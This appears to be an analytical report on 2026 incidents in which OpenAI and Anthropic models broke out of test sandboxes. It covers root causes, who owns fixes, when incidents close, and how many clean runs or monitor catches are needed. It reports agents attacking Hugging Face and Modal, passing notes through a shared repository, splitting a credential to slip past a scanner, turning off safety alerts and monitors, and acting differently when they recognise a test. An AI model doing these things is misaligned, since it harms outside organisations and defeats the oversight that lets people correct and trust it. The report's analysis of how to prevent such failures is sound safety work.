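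### Retraining with a suspected cause changed

The most direct way to test whether part of a model's training caused a behaviour is to train the model again without that part. Developers usually start from a saved checkpoint to avoid repeating all of the training. They continue training two copies of it, with one difference between the runs, and then give both copies the same tests.

Anthropic suspected that the cause was its decision to leave out some training tasks designed to teach limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks like this and one without. Employees found the version without them more usable, and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic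 released that version. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

Anthropic had also penalised the second version for asking unnecessary questions, so the two differed in more than one way. A later experiment gave a clearer comparison. Anthropic took a checkpoint from the middle of reinforcement learning, trained a copy with a wider set of these tasks, and scored the models' biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the final Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy with the extra tasks about 2.8.

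The extra tasks evidently help, but a remedy can work without showing where a problem came from, and the checkpoint already had a high score before the two paths separated. Biased reasoning also can't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct. Several older models scored worse on this measure, yet in the hacking simulation Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 took severely harmful actions in only 21% to 39% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Something else must have made Mythos 5 more willing to act on its excuses. Anthropic reports that it found no single root cause.

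In another experiment relevant to OpenAI's explanation, Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, with weaknesses that were deliberately easy to exploit. None of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This result is better evidence that rewarded cheating can lead to such an attack than a rising curve is. However, the experiment tested Anthropic's model rather than OpenAI's, in a simulation, and OpenAI does not report a similar retraining experiment.

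### One root cause or several?

Safety researchers in other fields have long argued that searching for a root cause is a mistake. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, wrote in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that hazardous systems have several layers of defence, so a disaster usually requires several failures at once, none of them sufficient alone. In his view, choosing one failure as the root cause satisfies a social need for something to blame and does not reflect how the system failed.

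Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that any chain of causes has an arbitrary starting point, because an investigator can always ask what came before and tends to stop at something familiar or easy to fix. She proposes treating accidents as failures of control and asking why each level of an organisation, including its management, did not keep the system within safe limits.

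In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Peerally, Carr and colleagues argue that the method's name encourages hospital teams to look for one cause, that investigations are often of poor quality, and that the resulting fixes may be weak. Hospitals also tend to examine incidents one at a time, so they miss what the incidents have in common.

The July intrusion fits Cook's description well. It might not have happened if the agents had been able to abandon impossible tasks, if they had not shared Artifactory, if training had not rewarded probing, or if staff had stopped the runs in June. Leveson's question about stopping points also applies, because OpenAI's technical report examines the models and infrastructure in detail but leaves the staff's handling of the early signals to a separate review. A reader could conclude that the cause lay almost entirely in the technology.

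The usual reply is that a developer needs to find something specific it can change. An engineer who is told that "everything contributed" still doesn't know which training task to remove, and a company that waited for a complete explanation might fix nothing. For example, OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the October monitoring cases, but it could still make monitoring harder to remove.

An AI developer that has kept the model and the environment it ran in can rerun an incident a hundred times with one condition changed, which a hospital can't do with an operation. This lets the developer measure how much each condition matters and decide what to fix first. It can therefore accept Cook's objection that an incident has several causes and still rank them.

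Investigators ranking causes this way should also consider where else each cause might operate. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed. The misconfiguration was therefore a root cause by the usual definition, and it was quick and easy to fix. But Mythos 5 also tried to get past sandbox limits in simulations of ordinary software work, where that misconfiguration played no part. A developer that stopped investigating once it found the network setting would have left that tendency in the model.

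## Who owns the corrective actions?

The causes of the 2026 incidents lay in network settings, training tasks, test instructions and the models' tendencies. No single team at OpenAI or Anthropic controls all of those, so an investigation can end with a good list of fixes that nobody is required to make. A corrective action has an owner when one person or team must complete it by a set date and has the authority and staff to do so.

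When OpenAI's agents turned the package repository Artifactory into a message board, for example, no single team could make every fix. Security staff could close Artifactory's flaws and revoke the shared credential, but many research jobs relied on that credential. Researchers could stop their own test, but they did not control the network. Alignment staff were best placed to see why it mattered that agents were leaving notes for one another. Only the people who set the training tasks and rewards could stop later models from learning to do the same. The July responders repaired Artifactory, but OpenAI reports no change to the models or the tasks.

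When an outside firm tests a model, some corrective actions fall to that firm rather than the developer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was the testing firm involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Each developer could demand better checks or stop supplying models, but only Irregular could correct its test environments for all its customers. Irregular could not change how a model behaved once the model found a way out of an environment.

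### Who decides during an incident at OpenAI?

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI accepted that recognising this kind of behaviour can take expertise from alignment, safety, security and post-training teams. It said it would add a misalignment protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Besides setting escalation triggers, the protocol is meant to settle two matters:

- **Who must join a response.** OpenAI will specify the teams more precisely, including "relevant security and safety personnel".
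- **Who holds each decision right.** The decisions include pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, coordinating notices to affected parties and approving restoration.

OpenAI promised to assign these decisions but did not say who would make them. It was more specific about stopping work. Staff paged about a severe alert can end the experiment, and the 30-minute rule sets when they should pause it. No comparable rule covers restarts. OpenAI decided workload by workload what could resume after July, but did not name who approved each one.

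The decision to restart a run needs an owner at least as much as the decision to stop it. OpenAI has not identified the person or team that let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. A sensible rule would let many people stop a run but very few restart one, and would exclude anyone waiting for the results from the restart decision.

The incident of 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet, tested the 30-minute rule. A responder was reviewing the run within minutes of the alert. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, his complaint alleges that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, people with the authority to stop the run were reviewing it but took far longer to act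 than the rule allows. They may have thought the alert was false, been unsure of their authority or lacked a quick way to stop the run.

Control Room, the shutdown system that OpenAI introduced in November, deals with the last of those possibilities. Raj reports that it already runs across the company's research infrastructure. Its 35-second delay comes from a cache that handles the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Raj does not say who approves the safety case each agent job needs before it can start.

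### OpenAI's governance bodies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from several departments. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards for the most capable models. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees those decisions. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI said its repairs had been subject to review through this structure.

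The advisory group can find a repair inadequate, but leadership decides whether to order a better one. Neither the advisory group nor a board committee seems suited to tracking dozens of individual repairs, and a board committee can't be expected to rule on a run in the middle of the night. They are better placed to ask whether the repairs as a whole are adequate and whether leadership is giving the repairs enough staff and time.

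OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework also assigns legal responsibility. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the EU code, with the Irish company's directors overseeing risk for EU purposes. This helps a regulator find the right company, but it doesn't establish who must carry out a repair such as rebuilding a sandbox. The framework's section on incidents mentions "open action items" only in connection with a retrospective, which OpenAI may hold "if needed". If OpenAI doesn't hold one, unfinished repairs might not be listed.

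Some of these arrangements were already changing in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. The company also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary that does not represent the OECD's official views.

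Moving safety specialists into other teams could bring them closer to the work they are meant to check. But somebody has to list the old team's unfinished tasks and hand over each one. The May framework still named the Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it.

### What did Anthropic assign, and to whom?

Anthropic has a more clearly defined accountable role. Since its first version in 2023, the company's main policy on catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has included a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for making sure the company carries out the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the role in 2024. But responsibility for a whole policy is much broader than responsibility for a particular fix, and Anthropic's August post on its corrective actions does not mention the officer.

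The largest reassignment of staff began in early April, before the July investigation, when Anthropic started a company-wide effort to strengthen its security. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features. Going by Anthropic's dates, the move can't have been a response to the incidents, although ITPro presents it as one.

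Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria are a good way to enforce ownership because people can't leave until the work is done. But Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. It had relied mostly on the configuration of the test environment, which belonged to somebody else in the July cases.

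Ownership was clearer for the defective training environments that Anthropic found during its April freeze. Anthropic asked the environments' owners to test and fix what they had built, while other teams rebuilt the checking system. Each repaired environment then needed a new certification, through a separate process, before it could be used in another training run. This is the most complete arrangement that either company has described. It still depends on reviewers judging warnings honestly, and they had wrongly dismissed some of them.

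Anthropic also gave new duties to outside evaluators. The practices apply to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it follows them internally too. Besides checking that an environment is sealed and that the task is solvable, evaluators should take several more specific steps:

- **Limit the connection.** By default, the environment may connect only to the model's own interface, and the access keys for that connection stay outside it.
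- **Prepare the trial escape.** The model first looks for flaws in the configuration, and ideally makes its attempt inside a second sandbox. If it succeeds, it must stop and report.
- **Give instructions about limits.** The prompt should tell the model not to access the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access. In the July incidents that claim was false, which may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real.
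- **Agree on exceptions.** If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

The evaluator is now responsible for most of the daily precautions, which makes sense because it runs the environment. Anthropic does not say in the post who verifies that an evaluator has followed them, what happens if it has not, or which organisation must contact a victim. In July, Anthropic notified the victims itself.

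### The main commitments

OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will have access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each project requires. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports, from which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

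thezvi welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Even with full access, assessors could only report that a repair was missing. Someone at OpenAI would have to make it.

The table lists the main commitments from the companies' documents and the press accounts of them. An "owner" here can be a team or an outside body.

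| Commitment | Named owner | Deadline | Stated check | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** misalignment protocol with decision rights | not stated | not stated | General review by the advisory group and board committee | In development in August |
| **OpenAI:** pause work after a severe alert that staff cannot clear | Paged safety, security and research teams | 30 minutes | not stated | Announced in August; California alleges a two-hour delay on 20 September |
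| **OpenAI:** stronger isolation of research systems | not stated | not stated | Repeated security tests using its own models | Improved before training resumed in October |
| **OpenAI:** fast shutdown of research jobs | not stated | not stated | not stated | Control Room running in November |
| **OpenAI:** publish misalignment cases | Safety and alignment teams | 6 or 12 business days; none for large investigations | Employees can appeal to senior leadership | In use since September |
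| **OpenAI:** outside assessments | Four named organisations | Four months for Apollo; otherwise not stated | Public reports | Agreements signed on 16 November |
| **OpenAI:** review its governance framework | Legal department oversees updates | Every 12 months | Board committee and Irish directors see material changes | not stated |
| **Anthropic:** repair defective training environments | The environments' owners | Before the next training run | New certification | Over 10% flagged during the freeze; some flaws still got through |
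| **Anthropic:** clear the high-risk training environments still on pause | not stated | not stated | Manual review or an updated classifier | Some still paused on 31 August |
| **Anthropic:** strengthen company security | Security team | No date; exit criteria for each team | The exit criteria | Most teams finished by early summer |
| **Anthropic:** safer outside evaluations | The evaluators | Before and during each evaluation | not stated | External tests running again by 31 August |
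| **Anthropic:** prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections | not stated | not stated | not stated | In development on 31 August |

No row names an individual. The companies may well have assigned individuals internally, and publishing their names could expose engineers to harassment or attackers. Publishing job titles would carry less risk and still let outsiders know whom to ask.

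Most of the commitments that have both an owner and a deadline are routine, such as recertifying an environment or reviewing a document once a year. OpenAI's protocol for deciding who is in charge during an incident has no owner or deadline.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

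OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn of the incident, depending on which day in August it found out. Making someone responsible for notifications could not have prevented that part of the delay, because it was a failure of detection. OpenAI then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Until then, Australian officials may have had no reason to check their logs or close the route the agents had used.

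OpenAI may have needed some of that time to confirm what its agents had reached. However, on the day it found the link, it told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved. Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations its models had entered. The Hugging Face case was already public and had everyone's attention at OpenAI, so somebody was bound to notify Hugging Face. Cases found later in a review of old records lack that pressure, so a named owner and a deadline matter most for them.

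If OpenAI had made one role responsible for sending a first notice within 72 hours of discovering that its agents had entered an outside system, the notice would have been due on 3 September even if the discovery came on 31 August. That is a week before the government actually received notice. The first notice would not have needed a full explanation.

On 26 August, while the case was still open, OpenAI promised to clarify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but gave no deadline. The framework it published on 16 September sets target dates for telling the public about simpler cases, but victims need to know sooner than the public. In October, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had notified affected organisations, IBTimes UK reports. Even if that is true of the Medicare case, it doesn't explain the delay.

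The number of cases makes an informal approach risky. California's complaint says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents but had made only 27 public by the time of the lawsuit. IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 successful attacks, so many may have had no victim to notify. Someone still has to review each incident to decide whether it did.

### One accountable owner or several?

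When a corrective action has a single owner, it is harder for people to assume that someone else is handling it. At least two groups at OpenAI saw the message board before July. If one person had been responsible for finding out what the board was and whether it was gone, that person would probably have looked for a new board when the service was rebuilt.

Giving corrective actions to the wrong single owner can be nearly as bad as having no owner. OpenAI's security staff took charge on 5 July and fixed the compromised server, the problem they understood. An alignment researcher in sole charge might have spent weeks studying the models' motives without securing the server. Shared ownership draws on what each group knows and avoids holding one person responsible for things only other teams can change.

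A company can combine the two by assigning each repair separately. Security would own the server repair, the training team would own the fix to the unsolvable task, and one incident lead would own the complete list, with the power to demand answers from both. Someone else should approve the restart, because an incident lead under pressure to finish has a reason to judge the repairs complete. This takes time and requires meetings, so it suits serious incidents better than the thousands of minor ones.

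People may resist owning a corrective action if they think ownership means taking the blame. Software engineers have tried to separate the two through blameless review. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) that engineers who expect punishment leave out details others need to understand a failure. A review should therefore let them explain what they saw and why their actions made sense to them at the time.

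A blameless review can still assign responsibility for repairs. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a widely used handbook on running large computer systems, recommends blameless reviews, and its sample review lists an owner beside each follow-up task. *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), also from Google, advises giving a task one owner and several collaborators, since tasks without a clear owner are less likely to get done.

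The on-call staff who advised on 27 June that a run could continue are the obvious people to hear from. If OpenAI punished them, it might learn less about why the advice seemed reasonable, and the next responders might write less down. Those responders could also become so cautious that they paused everything, though after July that may be the smaller danger. OpenAI can hear from the staff and avoid punishing them without having them rewrite the alert rules.

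One objection to blameless review is that it can protect the people with the most power. OpenAI told Axios that the incidents came from insufficient security controls and from models advancing faster than it expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. In that explanation, OpenAI blamed nobody, but it also left out any decisions about staffing or release dates. A good blameless review would examine executives' decisions as closely as engineers' and assign corrective actions to executives too.

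Courts work differently because their job includes finding fault. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Bonta calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that he is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Staff who expect their words to appear in a lawsuit have good reason to be guarded, even if their employer promises not to blame them.

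The lawsuit could still result in an owner and a deadline for some repairs. California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state is also seeking an injunction, which a judge could use to order specific changes by specific dates.

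## When can an incident be closed?

A team can finish a corrective action on time and still leave the problem unsolved. People who call an incident "closed" may mean any of three things:

- **Restoration:** the affected service works again.
- **Completion:** staff have carried out every corrective action on the list.
- **Verification:** someone has evidence that the actions worked.

When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, it had restored Artifactory and completed the repairs it later listed, but it had little evidence that the repairs worked. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory service had failed. However, agents regained internet access about a day after the restart.

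OpenAI set much stricter conditions after the attack on Hugging Face, but they still mostly concern whether safeguards are in place. OpenAI decides separately whether each workload can resume, and requires limits on its environment, network access and prompts, as well as monitoring and review. Staff can confirm all of these without knowing whether the model will behave differently. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, told reporters in August that the measures were "by no means sufficient" because models were improving so quickly, according to Mint's *When AI goes rogue*.

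### How do older industries decide?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and sends safety recommendations to regulators and companies. It can't force anyone to follow them, but it decides how to record the response. "Closed—Acceptable Action" means the recipient did what the Board asked, and "Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action" means it met the same aim in another way. The Board can also close a recommendation that the recipient has refused, recording it as "Closed—Unacceptable Action", if it sees no point in arguing further.

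OpenAI and Anthropic publish nothing like the statuses the NTSB gives its safety recommendations. If a company promises a fix and never mentions it again, readers can't tell whether staff finished it, replaced it or dropped it. But even the NTSB's best status mainly shows that the recipient acted, not that the action prevents accidents.

Under US nuclear regulation (Criterion XVI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50), operators must promptly identify and correct any condition "adverse to quality", such as a malfunction or a defective part. If the condition is significant, they must also determine its cause, take action "to preclude repetition", document both and report them to management. This wording may change, because a May 2025 executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations and issue final rules within 18 months.

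OpenAI could not close its October monitoring cases under that standard, because it has not explained them, and Anthropic would struggle to close the Mythos 5 incident for the same reason. A strict rule could keep some AI incidents open for years, since nobody may ever fully explain a learned behaviour. That would be tolerable if the developer could resume work under temporary restrictions while the incident stayed open and someone remained responsible for it.

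In guidelines of 29 September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It said they were hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

Makers of medical devices must check whether a fix worked and verify that it has not made the device less safe. These duties are in ISO 13485, an international standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its own wording on corrective action with this standard on 2 February 2026. The second duty would be useful for AI, where a fix can backfire. For example, penalising a model's stated reasoning can teach it to hide misconduct.

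In FDA recalls, an "effectiveness check" only confirms that the company's customers received the recall notice and acted on it. For some recalls, the company must check every customer. An AI developer could similarly check that copies of a model have been shut down. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down the model family behind the intrusion, but six days later they found another checkpoint running.

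How much proof a fix needs depends partly on the kind of fix. *RCA2* (2015), the National Patient Safety Foundation's guide for hospitals, ranks corrective actions as stronger the less they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. It recommends that each review produce at least one action ranked stronger or intermediate, and that every action have a measure of success. The rankings of the AI examples below are a judgement based on similar fixes in the guide.

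| Rank in RCA2 | Hospital example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Tubing that fits only the correct connector | OpenAI removes Artifactory from the research sandboxes altogether |
| Intermediate | A checklist, or more staff | A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and pages a responder |
| Weaker | A warning label, a new policy or staff training | A prompt tells the model not to use the internet |

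Retraining a model is hard to place in this ranking. RCA2 puts staff training in the weaker group, partly because people forget. Retraining sounds stronger because it changes every copy of the new model at once, but it usually makes a behaviour less frequent rather than impossible, so the developer has to measure how often the behaviour still occurs.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

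(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The table uses the exact formula.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Recurrences in 10,000 runs at that rate |
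|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6,300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

OpenAI recorded three failed attempts after rebuilding Artifactory, which would be consistent with a route that worked most of the time. Three hundred clean runs support the claim that the recurrence rate is below 1%, but if the developer launches 20,000 agents, as on the scale of July, a 1% rate means 200 recurrences. Testers would need 60,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one recurrence. Even one may be too many, since a single agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials and posted them for all the other agents.

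Small tests often miss rare behaviour. In training, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying its surroundings were simulated in about 0.025% of episodes. If a behaviour occurred at that rate, a test of 300 runs would miss it about 93% of the time. If one of the 300 runs failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 1.6%, so testers can't dismiss a single failure as chance.

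The calculation also assumes that runs don't affect one another, which was untrue in July, when about 700 agents joined the same attack. If testers want to know whether a group of agents will attack an outside company, each group counts as one run, however many agents it contains. If ten experiments with 1,000 agents each produced no attacks, the upper bound on the chance of an attack would still be 26% per experiment. A checker that detects only half of the failures doubles the bound, to 6 ÷ n.

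A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Suppose a model has 300 clean runs, but it recognises 80% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 60 runs are then evidence of how it behaves outside tests, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1% to about 5%. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommended in its September guidelines that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further work.

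Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might be more careful with real systems, but they might also mistake a real system for a simulated one, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

More runs don't help if the tests leave out the situation that causes the problem. Anthropic admits in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Ten times as many runs of the old tests would have given a tighter bound on how the model behaved in those tests, but would not have shown how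 it behaves in that kind of exercise.

### Tests of detection and tests of behaviour

To close an incident, a developer can offer evidence that it would catch the behaviour next time, or that the model is less likely to repeat it. OpenAI relied mainly on the first kind of evidence in an earlier case, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model built to work alone for long periods got around its sandbox during limited internal use. It was told to post some results only on Slack, but it spent about an hour finding a vulnerability so that it could also submit them to a public GitHub project. In another task, it split an access credential into pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't detect it.

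OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained it to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity and restored limited access.

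OpenAI does not give the number of replays, the catch rate or any pass mark set in advance. The misses it rated as low include one in which the model explored other live machines without good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. The model did no reported damage, but its behaviour looks a lot like the probing that came before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also warns in a footnote that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. A replay without misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed.

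OpenAI published that account on 20 July and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, its responders linked the company's agents to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI does not say in either account whether the same model was involved. Both claims can be true, because the attack came from evaluations that ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. But a reader of the 20 July post could easily have thought the problem of models escaping their sandboxes was under control.

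The replay of the July attack isolates detection better, because OpenAI fed the agents' recorded behaviour to its new monitoring system and the agents could not act differently. In August, OpenAI claimed that the system gave more than a day's warning before the breach, and by 29 October it claimed more than 30 hours. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking* adds that the company believes this would have left time to step in before the models reached external services.

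That belief is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline. Agents first got secrets out of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so an alert 30 hours earlier would have come at 22:38 on 9 July. By then agents had been reaching the internet for almost two days, and at 08:30 that morning they had run code inside a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company. An alert would have needed a lead time of more than 44 hours to come before the Modal break-in. The new system would therefore probably have helped protect Hugging Face but been too late to protect Modal's customer.

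The replay also covers only one attack. If a monitor catches one incident out of one, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 5%. Catching twenty independent incidents out of twenty would raise the bound to 86%. If OpenAI tuned the monitors using the July transcripts, the single success is weaker evidence. The company also hasn't published how many false alarms the same settings produce. A team that gets too many false alarms may start dismissing real ones.

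Live detections, such as the one on 20 September, are better evidence that the whole process works, including the people. But they can't establish a detection rate, because escapes that nobody noticed aren't counted.

Anthropic tested both detection and behaviour. On detection, Anthropic ran several safeguards against its three main incidents:

- The classifiers that block hacking in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three.
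- The classifiers that block dangerous actions when Claude Code works without supervision would have stopped two.
- New monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run would have caught two, but not the Mythos 5 incident.
- New monitors that block actions during a run caught this kind of behaviour "reliably".

The first result is of limited use because testers switch those classifiers off for hacking tests. Otherwise, the classifiers would also block the authorised part of the test. The blocking monitors matter more because Anthropic can leave them on.

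Anthropic added the behavioural failures to its pre-release tests, which now include a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within its limits. Newer models did much better than Mythos 5 but still took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. These results are evidence of improvement, but the behaviour hasn't gone away, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it has. The company also expects that other gaps remain in its tests.

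Anthropic now runs the new tests routinely. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the document published with Mythos 5.2 has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, as Mythos 5 did. Such tests lose value over time. Anthropic put the transcript of the original incident online so that others could study it, and future models may read it in their training data. A model that recognises the scenario could pass without having otherwise improved.

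Evidence about monitors also goes out of date when the model changes. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. Replaying what older agents wrote in July can't show how well the same monitoring system would work on Astra.

### Did the same failures happen again?

The most demanding test of a closed incident is whether it recurs when the developer returns to normal work, and the result depends on what counts as the same incident.

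Whether a fix has worked depends on how the developer defines the incident. Agents had used a flaw to gain administrator access to Artifactory, and OpenAI blocked that route on 5 and 6 July. When agents tried to become administrators again on 9 July, they failed at first, but they reached the internet through a separate flaw. If OpenAI had defined the incident as misuse of the first flaw, it could have reported that the fix was holding while its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Under a broader definition, in which the incident was agents using a shared service to get out of their sandboxes, the fix had failed within about a day.

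A definition can also be too broad. An incident defined as "a model acted outside its limits" could never close, because that will probably happen again at every large developer. A developer could avoid both problems by writing down, before closing an incident, which future events would reopen it.

The table compares three later OpenAI incidents with the July attack. The last column is a judgement.

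| Date | What the agent did | Same failure as July? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Used a configuration error to reach the internet during a training run | New opening, same behaviour |
| 3 October | Suppressed safety alerts while creating evaluation tasks | New behaviour, perhaps with the same cause |
| 6 October | Removed a monitor while copying a program | New behaviour, perhaps with the same cause |

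The September incident is the clearest recurrence. The July agents were taking a test and this model was in training, but in both cases OpenAI had meant to keep the model off the internet and it got online anyway. The response was much better in September. On this evidence, OpenAI's work on detection had been more successful than its work on the model or its environment.

The October cases are harder to classify, because they could belong to the July incident or to a new one. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, OpenAI is investigating whether they reflect "benign overpersistence" or a specific tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI had already named persistence as one cause of the July attack, so if these agents were too persistent in trying to finish their tasks, that cause was still active and the July incident should stay open. A specific tendency to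 evade monitoring would be a new and arguably worse problem.

OpenAI is changing Auto Review, a system in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions, so that it detects and blocks attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. This should prevent a repeat of the incident, but it would not show whether the agent had become less likely to make such attempts.

Several cases that became public in the autumn had happened before the July repairs, so they were not recurrences. One was the June access to Australia's Medicare portal. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* explains that the model was looking for public statistics and had trouble finding them. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials. The case can't show whether later fixes worked, but it shows that the behaviour also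 occurred outside hacking tests, so securing those tests could not have been enough to prevent it.

Anthropic's fourth incident, from January, was also discovered late. The company had marked its July account as provisional. The same testing partner built the exercises in which all four incidents happened. Because nobody noticed the January incident at the time, Anthropic could not fix the misconfiguration before the later ones.

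Sealing the test environments would not have prevented the GitHub case, because the UK testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic promised in September to assess that case separately, and by late October it had called the behaviour severe. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes it as serious overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic's September assessment of its first four incidents had found biased reasoning and recklessness, but no attempt to conceal evidence. Those incidents had not shown anything like the false identities on GitHub, so a file closed on the basis of those four would have been incomplete.

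A developer can only count the recurrences it sees. According to NDTV Profit, reviewers inside OpenAI now compare reports from different cases to find recurring patterns. OpenAI has adapted the system for some outside customers. That version can pause a conversation and show the user what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. It does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, which protects customers' privacy but means the same failure could occur at several companies before anyone at OpenAI connected the cases.

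### Who should confirm that an incident is over?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to close their own incidents. For minor cases there is no practical alternative. Their staff know the systems and can act the same day, and outsiders could not sign off on each of the 80 or more incidents that OpenAI reportedly described to California's investigators. But the company judging whether a repair is good enough also wants to resume using the model it paused.

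Outside reviewers have so far looked mostly at how the models behaved, not at whether the repairs worked. Wijk and colleagues published their review of the Hugging Face attack on the same day as OpenAI's report, when many of the repairs were still in progress, so they could not test the finished versions. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings, but it hired the firm to assist its outside lawyers, and companies often keep such work confidential.

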